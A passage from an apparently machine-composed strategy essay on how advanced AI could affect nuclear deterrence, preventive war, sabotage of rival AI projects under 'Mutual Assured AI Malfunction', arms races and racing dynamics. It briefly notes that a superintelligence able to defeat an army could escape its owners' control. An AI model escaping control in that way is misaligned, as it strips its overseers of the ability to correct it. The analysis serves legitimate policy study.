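A breakthrough would therefore make a first strike much more tempting than the usual calculation suggests. It would also make failure worse, because all ten submarines would escape if the single method failed, whereas usually only one escapes when independent searches fail. B can protect itself by hiding its weapons in several different ways, such as keeping some missiles on land, so that no single method finds them all.

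### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under netting and move in short bursts at night or under cloud. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and on average land has both for about 30 per cent of hours, so continuous tracking requires radar.

Radar satellites have become far cheaper, but the cost of searching the same area has fallen much less. Fetter and Sankaran report that in the 2000s, watching a given area in reasonable detail 75 per cent of the time would have taken 88 large satellites, at about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million, but each can search only about a hundredth as much ground, so matching one large satellite would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Much cheaper launches also make a persistent watch over Russia or China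 more affordable, but it would still need hundreds or thousands of satellites.

Software would then have to pick out the launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary goods lorry. B might hide 100 of these among 200,000 lorries. Even if A's software recognised 99 per cent of the launchers and mistook only 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers, A would have about 2,100 targets to hit, and one launcher would not be among them.

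A might not know how good its software was, either. The US Air Force trained an experimental program to recognise a missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several seen from almost directly above. The program was right 25 per cent of the time, but its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent. Today's software should do better, but B has no reason to show A its best disguises before a war. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up in flight and confused the American Patriot defence system, which worked only after eleven changes to its software. A first strike would be over before A could make any such changes.

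### Disabling the command system

A wouldn't need to find B's missiles if it could disable the command system used to launch them. The American command system includes more than 150 parts, such as warning satellites, radars and flying command posts. Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, however good the attacker's software is.

Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to undermine nuclear deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. It might delay B's order to retaliate while A hunted for B's remaining weapons. But A couldn't test its attack on B's real network without seeming to start a war, so it would have to practise on a model of a system it only partly understood. B can also keep several separate networks running different software. Cheap satellites would help B in this case, because thousands of small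 communications satellites are much harder to destroy than a few large ones.

Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders have a letter from the prime minister to open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to pass launch authority to local commanders if the General Staff didn't respond after a nuclear attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. An attacker would have to assume that it might work. Arrangements like these are cheap compared with new submarines, but they make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

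### Intercepting the missiles

Missile defences would have to track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them from decoys and hit them within half an hour. If B fires 100 warheads and each interception is independent, A needs a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each warhead to have even a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

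B can usually add warheads and decoys for less than A pays for interceptors. Pimpale thinks AI could reverse this. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while B's costs stayed the same, A could afford to put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale's own evidence supports a smaller cost reduction. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and administration account for about half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, a $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million. Pimpale argues that AI would also make parts cheaper, since a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. He forecasts that costs could fall tenfold by the mid-2030s.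 The interceptor would then cost $1 million, the same as the missile, and a few cheap decoys would again leave A spending more than its opponent.

Defences would be more useful after a first strike. If A destroyed 90 per cent of B's 300 warheads and intercepted 90 per cent of the rest, three would get through. Nuclear strategists disagree about whether that would count as success. Most academics think the prospect of even a few nuclear explosions makes such an attack senseless. American policy has long been to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If A's leaders thought the same way, AI could weaken deterrence long before it enabled A to destroy all of B's warheads in a first strike.

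B could also go around the defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly carry a nuclear warhead thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle a bomb into an enemy port.

### Better sensors against better deception

Lieber and Press think hiding weapons is becoming harder everywhere. In 1991 the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can process their data much faster. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, also fears that widespread sensors and large-scale data analysis will let states reliably detect mobile missiles and submarines (Gottemoeller (2021)).

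Edward Geist, one of the RAND researchers who studied deception on the conventional battlefield, reaches the opposite conclusion in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. He expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) explains Geist's reasoning. More data doesn't help A if some of it is false and A can't tell which. To know what to ignore, A needs information from outside the suspect data, and B may have tampered with that too. B also knows its own forces better than A does, so it can simulate A's attack and test which countermeasures work.

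Lieber and Press disagree with Geist less than it first appears. They accept that the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their nuclear forces, but expect weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle to do so. Geist assumes that the threatened state will keep adapting, which is a safer assumption about Russia or China than about North Korea.

Geist's argument is weakest when B doesn't know that it has to adapt. B would notice thousands of new satellites, but it might not notice that A had a much better model for analysing data A already collected. Winter-Levy warns that, for a time, this could let A find weapons that B thought were safe. But B could build decoys and keep more submarines at sea without knowing about the breakthrough. Geist has the better argument when B is a large and alert nuclear power, because A has to see through every one of B's deceptions.

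### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

If A managed to neutralize B's nuclear forces, it would be in roughly the position of the United States in 1945, when no other country had the bomb. The American monopoly is the closest historical test of what a country can achieve with a weapon its rivals can't match.

Senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union first. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. American leaders rejected the idea. Winter-Levy says they doubted that the public would tolerate such an attack and didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

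The Soviet Union conceded little while only the United States had the bomb. Stalin's government rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, supported the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. The United States sent bombers to Britain but relied on cargo planes to supply the city until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have deterred him from invading Western Europe, though it is hard to show that he would otherwise have done so. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and about four years earlier than the CIA had thought most likely.

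Someone who expects AI to bring dominance could object that this was a weak monopoly. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. Superintelligence might give A far more weapons and better ones. Pimpale adds that very accurate warheads could be much less powerful. He thinks a first strike with them might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which would weaken the moral restraint that held American leaders back.

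These are reasonable objections, and a more ruthless government might have used the monopoly differently. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, so the United States didn't have to find and destroy any. If B has hundreds, A's leaders would have to risk their own cities on a plan nobody could test in advance.

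## Why a growing lead could provoke a preventive attack

A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent, or just its ability to bargain, may decide to fight before that happens. This would be a *preventive war*, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. *Pre-emption* is a strike made because an enemy attack seems imminent. The textbook case is Israel's bombing of Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Israel expected war within days, though historians still argue about what Egypt intended. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor was preventive, because Israel feared a nuclear weapon that Iraq did not yet have.

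Writers on AI often call both preventive and pre-emptive attacks "pre-emptive". If China attacked American data centres to stop a superintelligence that was still a year away, the attack would be preventive, because the United States would not be about to attack anyone.

### A promise nobody can enforce

War destroys things both sides value, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off than fighting. In the 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why sensible governments sometimes fail to reach one.

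One reason rival states fight instead of compromising is that they misjudge each other's strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but it couldn't prove its strength to Russia without giving away its plans.

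A growing lead can provoke a preventive attack even when both sides agree about who is stronger, because of a *commitment problem*. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but no court or police force can hold it to the promise. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war but know that the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

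In Fearon's account, the declining state may attack without expecting an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. His example is the war over Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it could have used its control of so much oil to drive a hard bargain. Similarly, B might expect A to dictate the terms of every later dispute without ever expecting A to invade.

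Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in history than pre-emptive ones. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's sweeping claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest".

### Ten periods of peace or one war

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when B would fight. A and B are dividing something worth 1 in each of ten periods, such as the revenue from a disputed sea. If they go to war, the winner gets all of it from then on. B has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today and would suffer losses of 0.1 from the fighting, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 to B.

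Suppose A's progress in AI will cut B's chance of winning a war to 0.2 from the second period. The most A can give B today is the whole first period, worth 1. After that, A will leave B only enough to stop it fighting, which is 0.2 × 9 − 0.1 = 1.7. B can therefore get at most 2.7 from peace, which is less than it expects from war now, so it fights.

If war also lowers A's payoff by 0.1, both sides would do better by splitting all ten periods evenly, which would give each 5 instead of 4.9. But B can't accept that deal, because A would have a strong incentive to break it in the second period.

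If B's chance falls only to 0.45, B can get 1 + 0.45 × 9 − 0.1 = 4.95 from peace, so it keeps the peace. The table adds two cases in which war causes greater losses.

| B's chance of winning from the second period | Cost of war to B | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 2.7 | War |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 4.95 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | War |
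| 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |

**The size of the shift** matters because A can offer B only one period's worth of concessions before A becomes stronger. In this example, B fights if its chance of winning would fall below about 0.44 in a single step.

**The speed of the shift** matters just as much. If B's chance falls from 0.5 to 0.2 in six steps of 0.05, there is no war, because A can keep the peace by giving B 95 per cent of the first period, 85 per cent of the second, and so on down to 20 per cent of the seventh. B ends up as weak as in the first row of the table, but each step is small enough for A to compensate B when it happens.

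Raising **the cost of war** from 0.1 to 1.5 doesn't prevent war, because B would then be more reluctant to fight in later periods too, and A would exploit this by offering less. Peace holds only once the cost reaches 4. At a cost of 4.5, fighting later would be worth less than nothing to B, so A could leave B with nothing after the first period, but B would still prefer one good period to such a costly war.

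The result for moderate costs depends on A taking everything it can. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) lets the rising state promise more, up to the point where it would do better by fighting. If war costs A and B the same amount, a cost of 1.1 each is then enough to keep the peace after the large fall. Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could win by fighting. In his model of preventive war, fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, B attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d* / (1 − *d*). That threshold is about 11 percentage points when war destroys 10 per cent of the prize, and about 43 points when it destroys 30 per cent.

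As long as A and B can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, they are near the bottom row of the table. This makes war less likely, but it can also leave B with poor terms in peace. With a war cost of 4.5, A needs to give B only 0.5 out of the ten to avoid war.

In the real world, a period is roughly the time B needs to notice a change, negotiate and respond. If A's forces improve over a decade as they slowly adopt better AI models, the shift in power is spread in small steps over many periods. But the whole shift happens within a single period if AI research accelerates sharply within six months and a negotiation takes a year.

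A can also gain by limiting its advantage. If it lets B's chance of winning fall only to 0.45, it can keep the peace by giving B 4.9 over the ten periods, which leaves 5.1 for itself. If it takes the larger advantage, B attacks at once and A can expect only 4.9. Fearon points out that states in the old balance-of-power system similarly compensated their rivals after gaining territory. A modern equivalent might be a cap on A's largest training runs or a share of its computing power for B.

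### Why pre-emption is rarer

Fearon compares pre-emption to the situation of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose A and B each win 60 per cent of the wars they start and 40 per cent of the wars the other starts. If war does each side damage worth 5 per cent of what is at stake, each can expect a net 55 per cent from attacking first. Neither will accept less than that to keep the peace, and they can't both get it. If the damage is 15 per cent, each will accept 45 per cent, so neither would gain by attacking if they split the stakes evenly.

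Powell shows that the advantage of striking first can lead to war through the same mechanism as in preventive war. A state that decides to keep negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first, so its power falls as soon as it makes that decision.

Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks this advantage mostly makes other disputes harder to settle, by reducing the number of deals both sides would keep.

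### When the rival can see what is coming

In the ten-period example, A's strength grows by itself, but a government usually has to decide to build its strength. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, says that economic growth rarely produces shifts large and fast enough to cause a preventive war, and that most such shifts come from military investment. This changes the argument because A can foresee B's reaction before investing.

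If a rival can see everything the leader does, the leader knows that starting a dangerous programme would bring an attack, so it doesn't start one. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) concludes that peace prevails in this case. If the leader can hide its programme, it may try to finish a weapon before the rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

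In the ten-period example, B might need little evidence to attack. Suppose B isn't sure whether A's project will cut B's chance of winning to 0.2 or leave it at 0.5. If the chance stays at 0.5, peace could give B as much as 1 + 0.5 × 9 − 0.1 = 5.4. Fighting now gives B 4.9, so B attacks if it thinks the probability of the fall to 0.2 is above about 19 per cent. B would therefore often attack a project that would not have threatened it.

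The delay between investing in a weapon and becoming stronger also matters, as the political scientist David Lake points out on the blog Duck of Minerva. During that time, A has shown what it intends but can't yet defend itself any better than before.

This theory fits AI imperfectly, because companies would build most of their data centres even without military demand. A threat from B might persuade A's government to cancel a weapon, but the government would find it much harder to shut down a commercial industry.

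### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the fear of preventive attack as a deterrent. They call this system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Since every state knows this, none should try.

The sabotage would begin with spying and covert hacking, for example to spoil a training run without the developers noticing. If that failed, the rival could openly attack data centres and power stations, first through their computer networks, then with missiles. At the highest level of escalation, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

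A might bury its data centres to protect them from attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would cost far more and take years longer than building above ground. B could attack during construction, and a finished bunker would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* reports that they also propose making the system safer with measures such as communication and verification between the rivals, good methods of sabotage, mutual observation, and data centres in rural areas, where an attack would not hit civilians.

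Nuclear deterrence works by punishment, but MAIM works mainly by denial, so B has to act before A gets the advantage it seeks. B would almost certainly notice a nuclear attack on its cities, but it could easily miss that a training run in another country had produced a system far more capable than the last one.

### Could B see the threshold and stop A in time?

MIRI, an American research institute that wants to prevent the building of superintelligence, accepts MAIM's picture of the rivalry in *Refining MAIM* but doubts that the system would work or stay stable. MAIM requires a level of AI progress that rivals can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems.

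According to AI Frontiers, the proposal understates how hard such progress is to observe. Satellite images can be used to count data centres and estimate how much electricity they use, but they don't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new system. Suppose B decides to act when A gathers a million chips for one project. If A's researchers find a method that needs only a quarter of the computing power, A can reach the same capability with 250,000 chips while B still believes it has plenty of time. Spies inside A's laboratories could correct the mistake, so B's safety depends on good espionage. If A then tightens security at its laboratories, B becomes more likely to attack on suspicion.

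Even well-timed sabotage may achieve little. If A is seven months ahead and B destroys a data centre that takes nine months to replace, B is then two months ahead, and A has the same reason to attack B's project. A might also avoid most of the delay by moving the work to another site, because it can keep copies of a model in several places. Wildeford is sceptical of the whole framework in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

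Despite these objections, the ten-period example suggests that sabotage could greatly benefit both A and B even if it only delays A. If repeated sabotage turns one large fall in B's chances into several small ones, A and B have time to bargain, and B has less reason to start a war.

That depends on A not treating the sabotage as an act of war. A spoiled training run might look like an ordinary software fault. A cyberattack that cut power to a data centre could also cut power to a hospital, and a missile strike on American soil would put any president under great pressure to retaliate. The early steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are the safest but also the easiest for A to defend against or repair, so B has a reason to escalate further.

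In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into permanent dominance. They conclude that threats of sabotage will come whether or not anyone plans for them, so it is better to organise them. This is a good reply to people who hope that nobody will make such threats, but it doesn't show that organised threats would be stable, since agreed rules wouldn't help B see what A's researchers had discovered. The proposal is most convincing for very large projects that stand out from ordinary commercial AI, and least convincing for a breakthrough on computers that A already owns.

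### Osirak and other attacks on weapons programmes

States have attacked weapons programmes before, mostly nuclear ones. Levy argues in *Preventive War* that a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack when it crosses an important military threshold, the clearest being the acquisition of nuclear weapons. His examples include Israel's strikes on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and the American debate about bombing North Korea's nuclear sites in 1994. American leaders also used the fear of an Iraqi bomb to justify war in 1991 and especially in 2003.

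Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in a few minutes, and no war followed. But Iraq then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 war. Scholars disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to get one. The strike on Syria's reactor was more successful, since Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it.

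Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is closer to what MAIM proposes. It wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and for some time left the engineers unsure what was wrong. The sabotage delayed Iran's program without starting a war, but Iran didn't stop. It replaced the centrifuges and later installed many more.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a state can attack because it can't tell what its rival is developing. Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme by then, but it had obstructed inspectors for years, and the United States attacked on the basis of what Iraq might have been hiding. Debs and Monteiro's theory describes this danger well.

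None of the states attacked had nuclear weapons, and each was much weaker than the United States or Israel. States usually held back when the target could do more damage. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In 1994, a war with North Korea would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. The United States negotiated instead, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. These cases fit the model's prediction that states stay at peace if war would be harmful enough, even when a large shift in power is coming. They suggest that China would be very reluctant to bomb American data centres.

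AI is also a harder target than Iraq's Osirak reactor was. Iraq had bought the reactor from France and couldn't easily replace it, whereas a leading AI developer has many data centres and can copy its models between them.

This record is biased, because historians can count the programmes that states attacked but not the ones that governments never started for fear of attack. MAIM is supposed to work through that fear. Past raids are better evidence of what happens after deterrence fails than of how often it succeeds.

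### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to develop AGI also show why such a race would be dangerous.

Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. If both are true, China should see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might then risk a limited attack, hoping that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons.

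They see three ways the United States could race without running this risk, and none of them helps the case for racing:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- The United States might keep the project secret. But the project would need so much electricity, so many chips and so many researchers that China would probably notice.
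- China might expect to win the race itself. But that would mean a race so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

Security doesn't solve the problem either, because if China can't keep up with the United States by stealing the research, it has a stronger reason to attack.

The first reply is the weakest, because the United States could want a head start without believing that China was already racing. China might ignore superintelligence today and change its mind in two years. The argument also moves quickly from China having a reason to attack to China attacking. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence, so their case depends on Chinese leaders believing that they could keep an attack limited.

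They add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. An AI system able to defeat a great power's army could also defeat its owner if it escaped control, and the few people who commanded it could use it to overthrow their own democracy.

They conclude from this that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

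Cooperation looks easy here because a state expects to gain little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would cooperate. If it were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the other did, and the situation would be a *prisoner's dilemma*. People disagree about racing mostly because they disagree about this number, which will be higher for someone who thinks engineers can keep superintelligence under control than for someone who expects them to fail.

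Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is the rational choice. The United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it races to build one. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even if both governments remained just as selfish.

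### Leaders who doubt the prize

B's leaders have a reason to attack only if they believe that A's lead will become decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes three schools of thought among experts. Experts in the first expect whoever builds superintelligence to dominate everyone else, those in the second expect humanity to lose control of it, and those in the third expect AI to take over much human work without letting any state prevail over all the others.

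A government of the third school would compete with A for markets and weapons but would see little need for sabotage. A government of the first school might attack unless it thought it could win. A government that feared losing control of AI would have a reason to stop any project to build superintelligence, even an ally's. A promise from A to use its superintelligence kindly would not reassure that government.

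Mateusz found no clear statement from China's Communist Party in early 2025 that it was seeking a decisive advantage through AI. The evidence suggested that the party was more interested in particular applications. That makes a preventive attack less likely for now. But Mateusz also warns that if neither state can gain a decisive advantage, a race for one could leave both with much more dangerous weapons and no winner, as in the Cold War. Both would also have risked a preventive attack during the race.

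B's doubts about superintelligence protect A only while they last. If B's leaders took superintelligence seriously from the start, they would have years to negotiate limits, recruit spies and prepare quiet forms of sabotage. But if a sudden breakthrough changed their minds after they had dismissed it, they would have had no time to prepare, and missiles might be the only way left to stop A in time.

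## How a forerunner's choices look to its rivals

State B has to guess at the intentions of A's leaders from what they build, buy and say, so something A does to protect itself can look to B like preparation for an attack. If B arms in response, A faces a stronger rival and may feel less safe than before, though neither government wanted a contest. Scholars of international relations call this the *security dilemma*.

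Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, gave an unintended example on 1 December 2026. He said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and wanted strategic stability, but would insist on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Because a balance that favours the United States is unfavourable to China, Chinese leaders could believe everything Colby said and still conclude that they needed stronger forces.

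### Jervis's four cases

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the danger depends on two conditions. One is the *offence-defence balance*, which is how hard a successful attack is compared with a successful defence. Jervis measured it partly by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The other condition is whether a state can tell its rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones.

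Suppose A spends 10 on forces that could attack B, and offsetting them costs B twice as much. B spends 20. If B's new forces could also attack A, A needs 40 to offset them, B then needs 80, and the spending keeps doubling. If defence costs only half as much as attack, B spends 5. A then needs only 2.5 to offset B's forces and has already spent 10, so spending stops rising. If B spends its money on coastal forts, which can't attack A, A has no reason to respond, whatever defence costs.

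| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell the two apart | The most dangerous case, because each side's search for safety threatens the other | A milder dilemma, in which both sides can be safe at once |
| States can tell them apart | Peaceful states can avoid alarming each other, but an aggressor may win; its purchases give some warning | The safest case |

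### One model for attack and defence

Most military AI belongs in the top row of the table. A model that finds flaws in A's networks so that engineers can fix them will find flaws in B's networks too. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials can apply the same reasoning to American models.

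AI is also hard to count. In the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites photographed missile silos, and the two governments could base treaties on the totals. Photographs of a data centre don't show what its chips are doing, and a developer can make another thousand copies of a model without putting up a new building.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about superintelligence. They argue that a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that states have been able to verify agreements under just these conditions. A dedicated government programme could fit that description, but today's frontier models fit it much less well, since American companies train them for paying customers and also sell them to the Pentagon.

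Whether AI favours attack or defence is less settled because it depends on the application, so A has some control over how threatening it looks. Decoys and repaired networks should alarm B much less than software that tracks B's submarines. If A publishes its software repairs, B can install them and check for itself that they work.

### How investment can change the balance

A technology can also move from one column of Jervis's table to the other. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model ground invasions and cyberattacks. When both sides invest more in these models, the increase favours the attacker while total investment is low and the defender once it is high.

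Software flaws illustrate why. Suppose an attacker and a defender independently search a program that has ten flaws, using equally good tools, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If each side has a 10 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the chance that the attacker can use it is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
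|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.9 | 61 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2.5 | 94 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.9 | 61 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 0.1 | 9 per cent |

Better tools help the attacker at first because both sides find more flaws but rarely the same ones. Later, the defender has already repaired nearly all the flaws the attacker could find.

This is encouraging for the long run, provided that the defender can repair what it finds and programmers don't add new flaws as fast as the tools remove old ones. It is less encouraging for a rival that is behind. Suppose A's tools find 90 per cent of flaws and B's find 50 per cent. In a program with ten flaws, A can then exploit an average of 4.5 on B's side, while B can exploit only 0.5 on A's. A can truthfully say that its investment is making its own networks safe, even though B is more exposed than ever.

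### When arming makes a state less safe

Charles Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that some arms races are the best choice open to a state in a bad situation, although Jervis's table might suggest that arming is usually a mistake. Glaser considers an arms race harmful when the state had a better option, such as restraint or an arms-control agreement.

Arming is reasonable when a state couldn't otherwise defend itself, when its rival probably wants to expand whatever the state does, or when the rival can't afford to match the buildup. It can backfire if the rival responds so strongly that the state's forces become less effective against it than before, or if the rival concludes that the state is "greedy", Glaser's word for a state that wants more than security, and becomes more willing to fight.

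Germany already had the strongest army in Europe when it began building a battle fleet in 1898 to put pressure on Britain. The fleet cost a fortune and made Britain an enemy. Britain built more battleships of its own, then settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907.

For AI, then, A gains little from holding back if B would race anyway. But if B is racing only because A is, A's programme creates the threat that was supposed to justify it. Mateusz fears that this could happen with the American commission's 2024 proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project. He cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who pointed out that the commission gave no evidence that China was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI. Mateusz also notes that supporters of racing have to show that it would leave the United States better off than not racing, and not just ahead of China, since both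 countries could end up worse off.

A can try to show B that it isn't greedy, but only some signals carry information. Suppose B sees a 30 per cent chance that A is greedy. Any government would say that it wants stability, so a speech like Colby's should leave B's estimate at 30 per cent. Now suppose A accepts a limit on its AI that requires real sacrifice, which a greedy state would do 10 per cent of the time and a state that only wants security 50 per cent of the time. B's estimate should fall to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.35), or about 8 per cent. If A instead builds a system that greedy states build 90 per cent of the time and others 60 per cent, the estimate rises only to 39 per cent, because states that only want security often build such systems too, out of fear.

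### A race in which everyone knows the score

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a reason to doubt that rivals would be safer if they knew more about each other's progress. It models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (every precaution). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins.

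The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe. An unsafe AI causes a disaster, which gives everyone a payoff of 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if its rival does, where e is the *enmity* between them. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival with a safe AI is as bad for a team as the disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader takes care s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own care to just under s − d, and winning would then be worth that much to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore gives up as long as e × s is no greater than d, so the most care the leader can take without being overtaken is d ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's level of care is only 0.2 and the risk of disaster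 is 80 per cent. With a lead of 1, there is no risk.

The table shows the average risk with an enmity of 1. Each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and the maximum.

| What each team knows | Risk if maximum skill is 2 | Risk if maximum skill is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0 | 50 per cent |
| Its own skill | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Both teams' skill | 42 per cent | 67 per cent |

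A leader that knows it is barely ahead has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason, since the gap in skill is probably too large for a little extra speed to matter. But most of the added risk in these examples comes from teams learning their own position. Learning the rival's position adds a smaller risk in one example and none in the other, so the model is a weak argument for keeping rivals from learning each other's positions.

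The model also leaves out agreements. The teams can learn each other's skill but have no way to promise to be careful or to check that the other is. Inspectors who could confirm a rival's precautions would probably provide much more useful information than knowledge of its skill does.

### What openness does to a lead

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that openness about safety methods and goals was probably good in both the short and the long term. He worried more about openness in code, scientific results and possibly capabilities, because it could make the competition closer just as advanced AI arrived, and a developer that skipped every precaution that took time might then win.

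If the forerunner, A, has published its methods and its rival, B, has caught up, A can't pause to test a dangerous model without falling behind. In the race model, A's lead has fallen to 0, so any care it takes over safety would put it behind B.

Bostrom recognised that openness also makes one group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. Rivals then have less to fear from losing. A could get some of the advantages of both openness and secrecy by publishing how it tests its models but not how it builds them. The two can't be fully separated, because a technique that makes a model follow orders more reliably also makes it a better weapon.

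### Dominance, coalition or an agreed pace

A forerunner that cares how it looks to its rivals has roughly three strategies available.

| Strategy | What B is likely to conclude | What someone would have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Race for dominance | A wants to dictate terms, so B should race too, steal the technology or sabotage the project | Nothing that requires B's consent |
| Coalition that keeps the lead and shares benefits | Joining may pay, but A's group will stay armed and in charge | That the benefits keep arriving, and that rivals who join have stopped competing |
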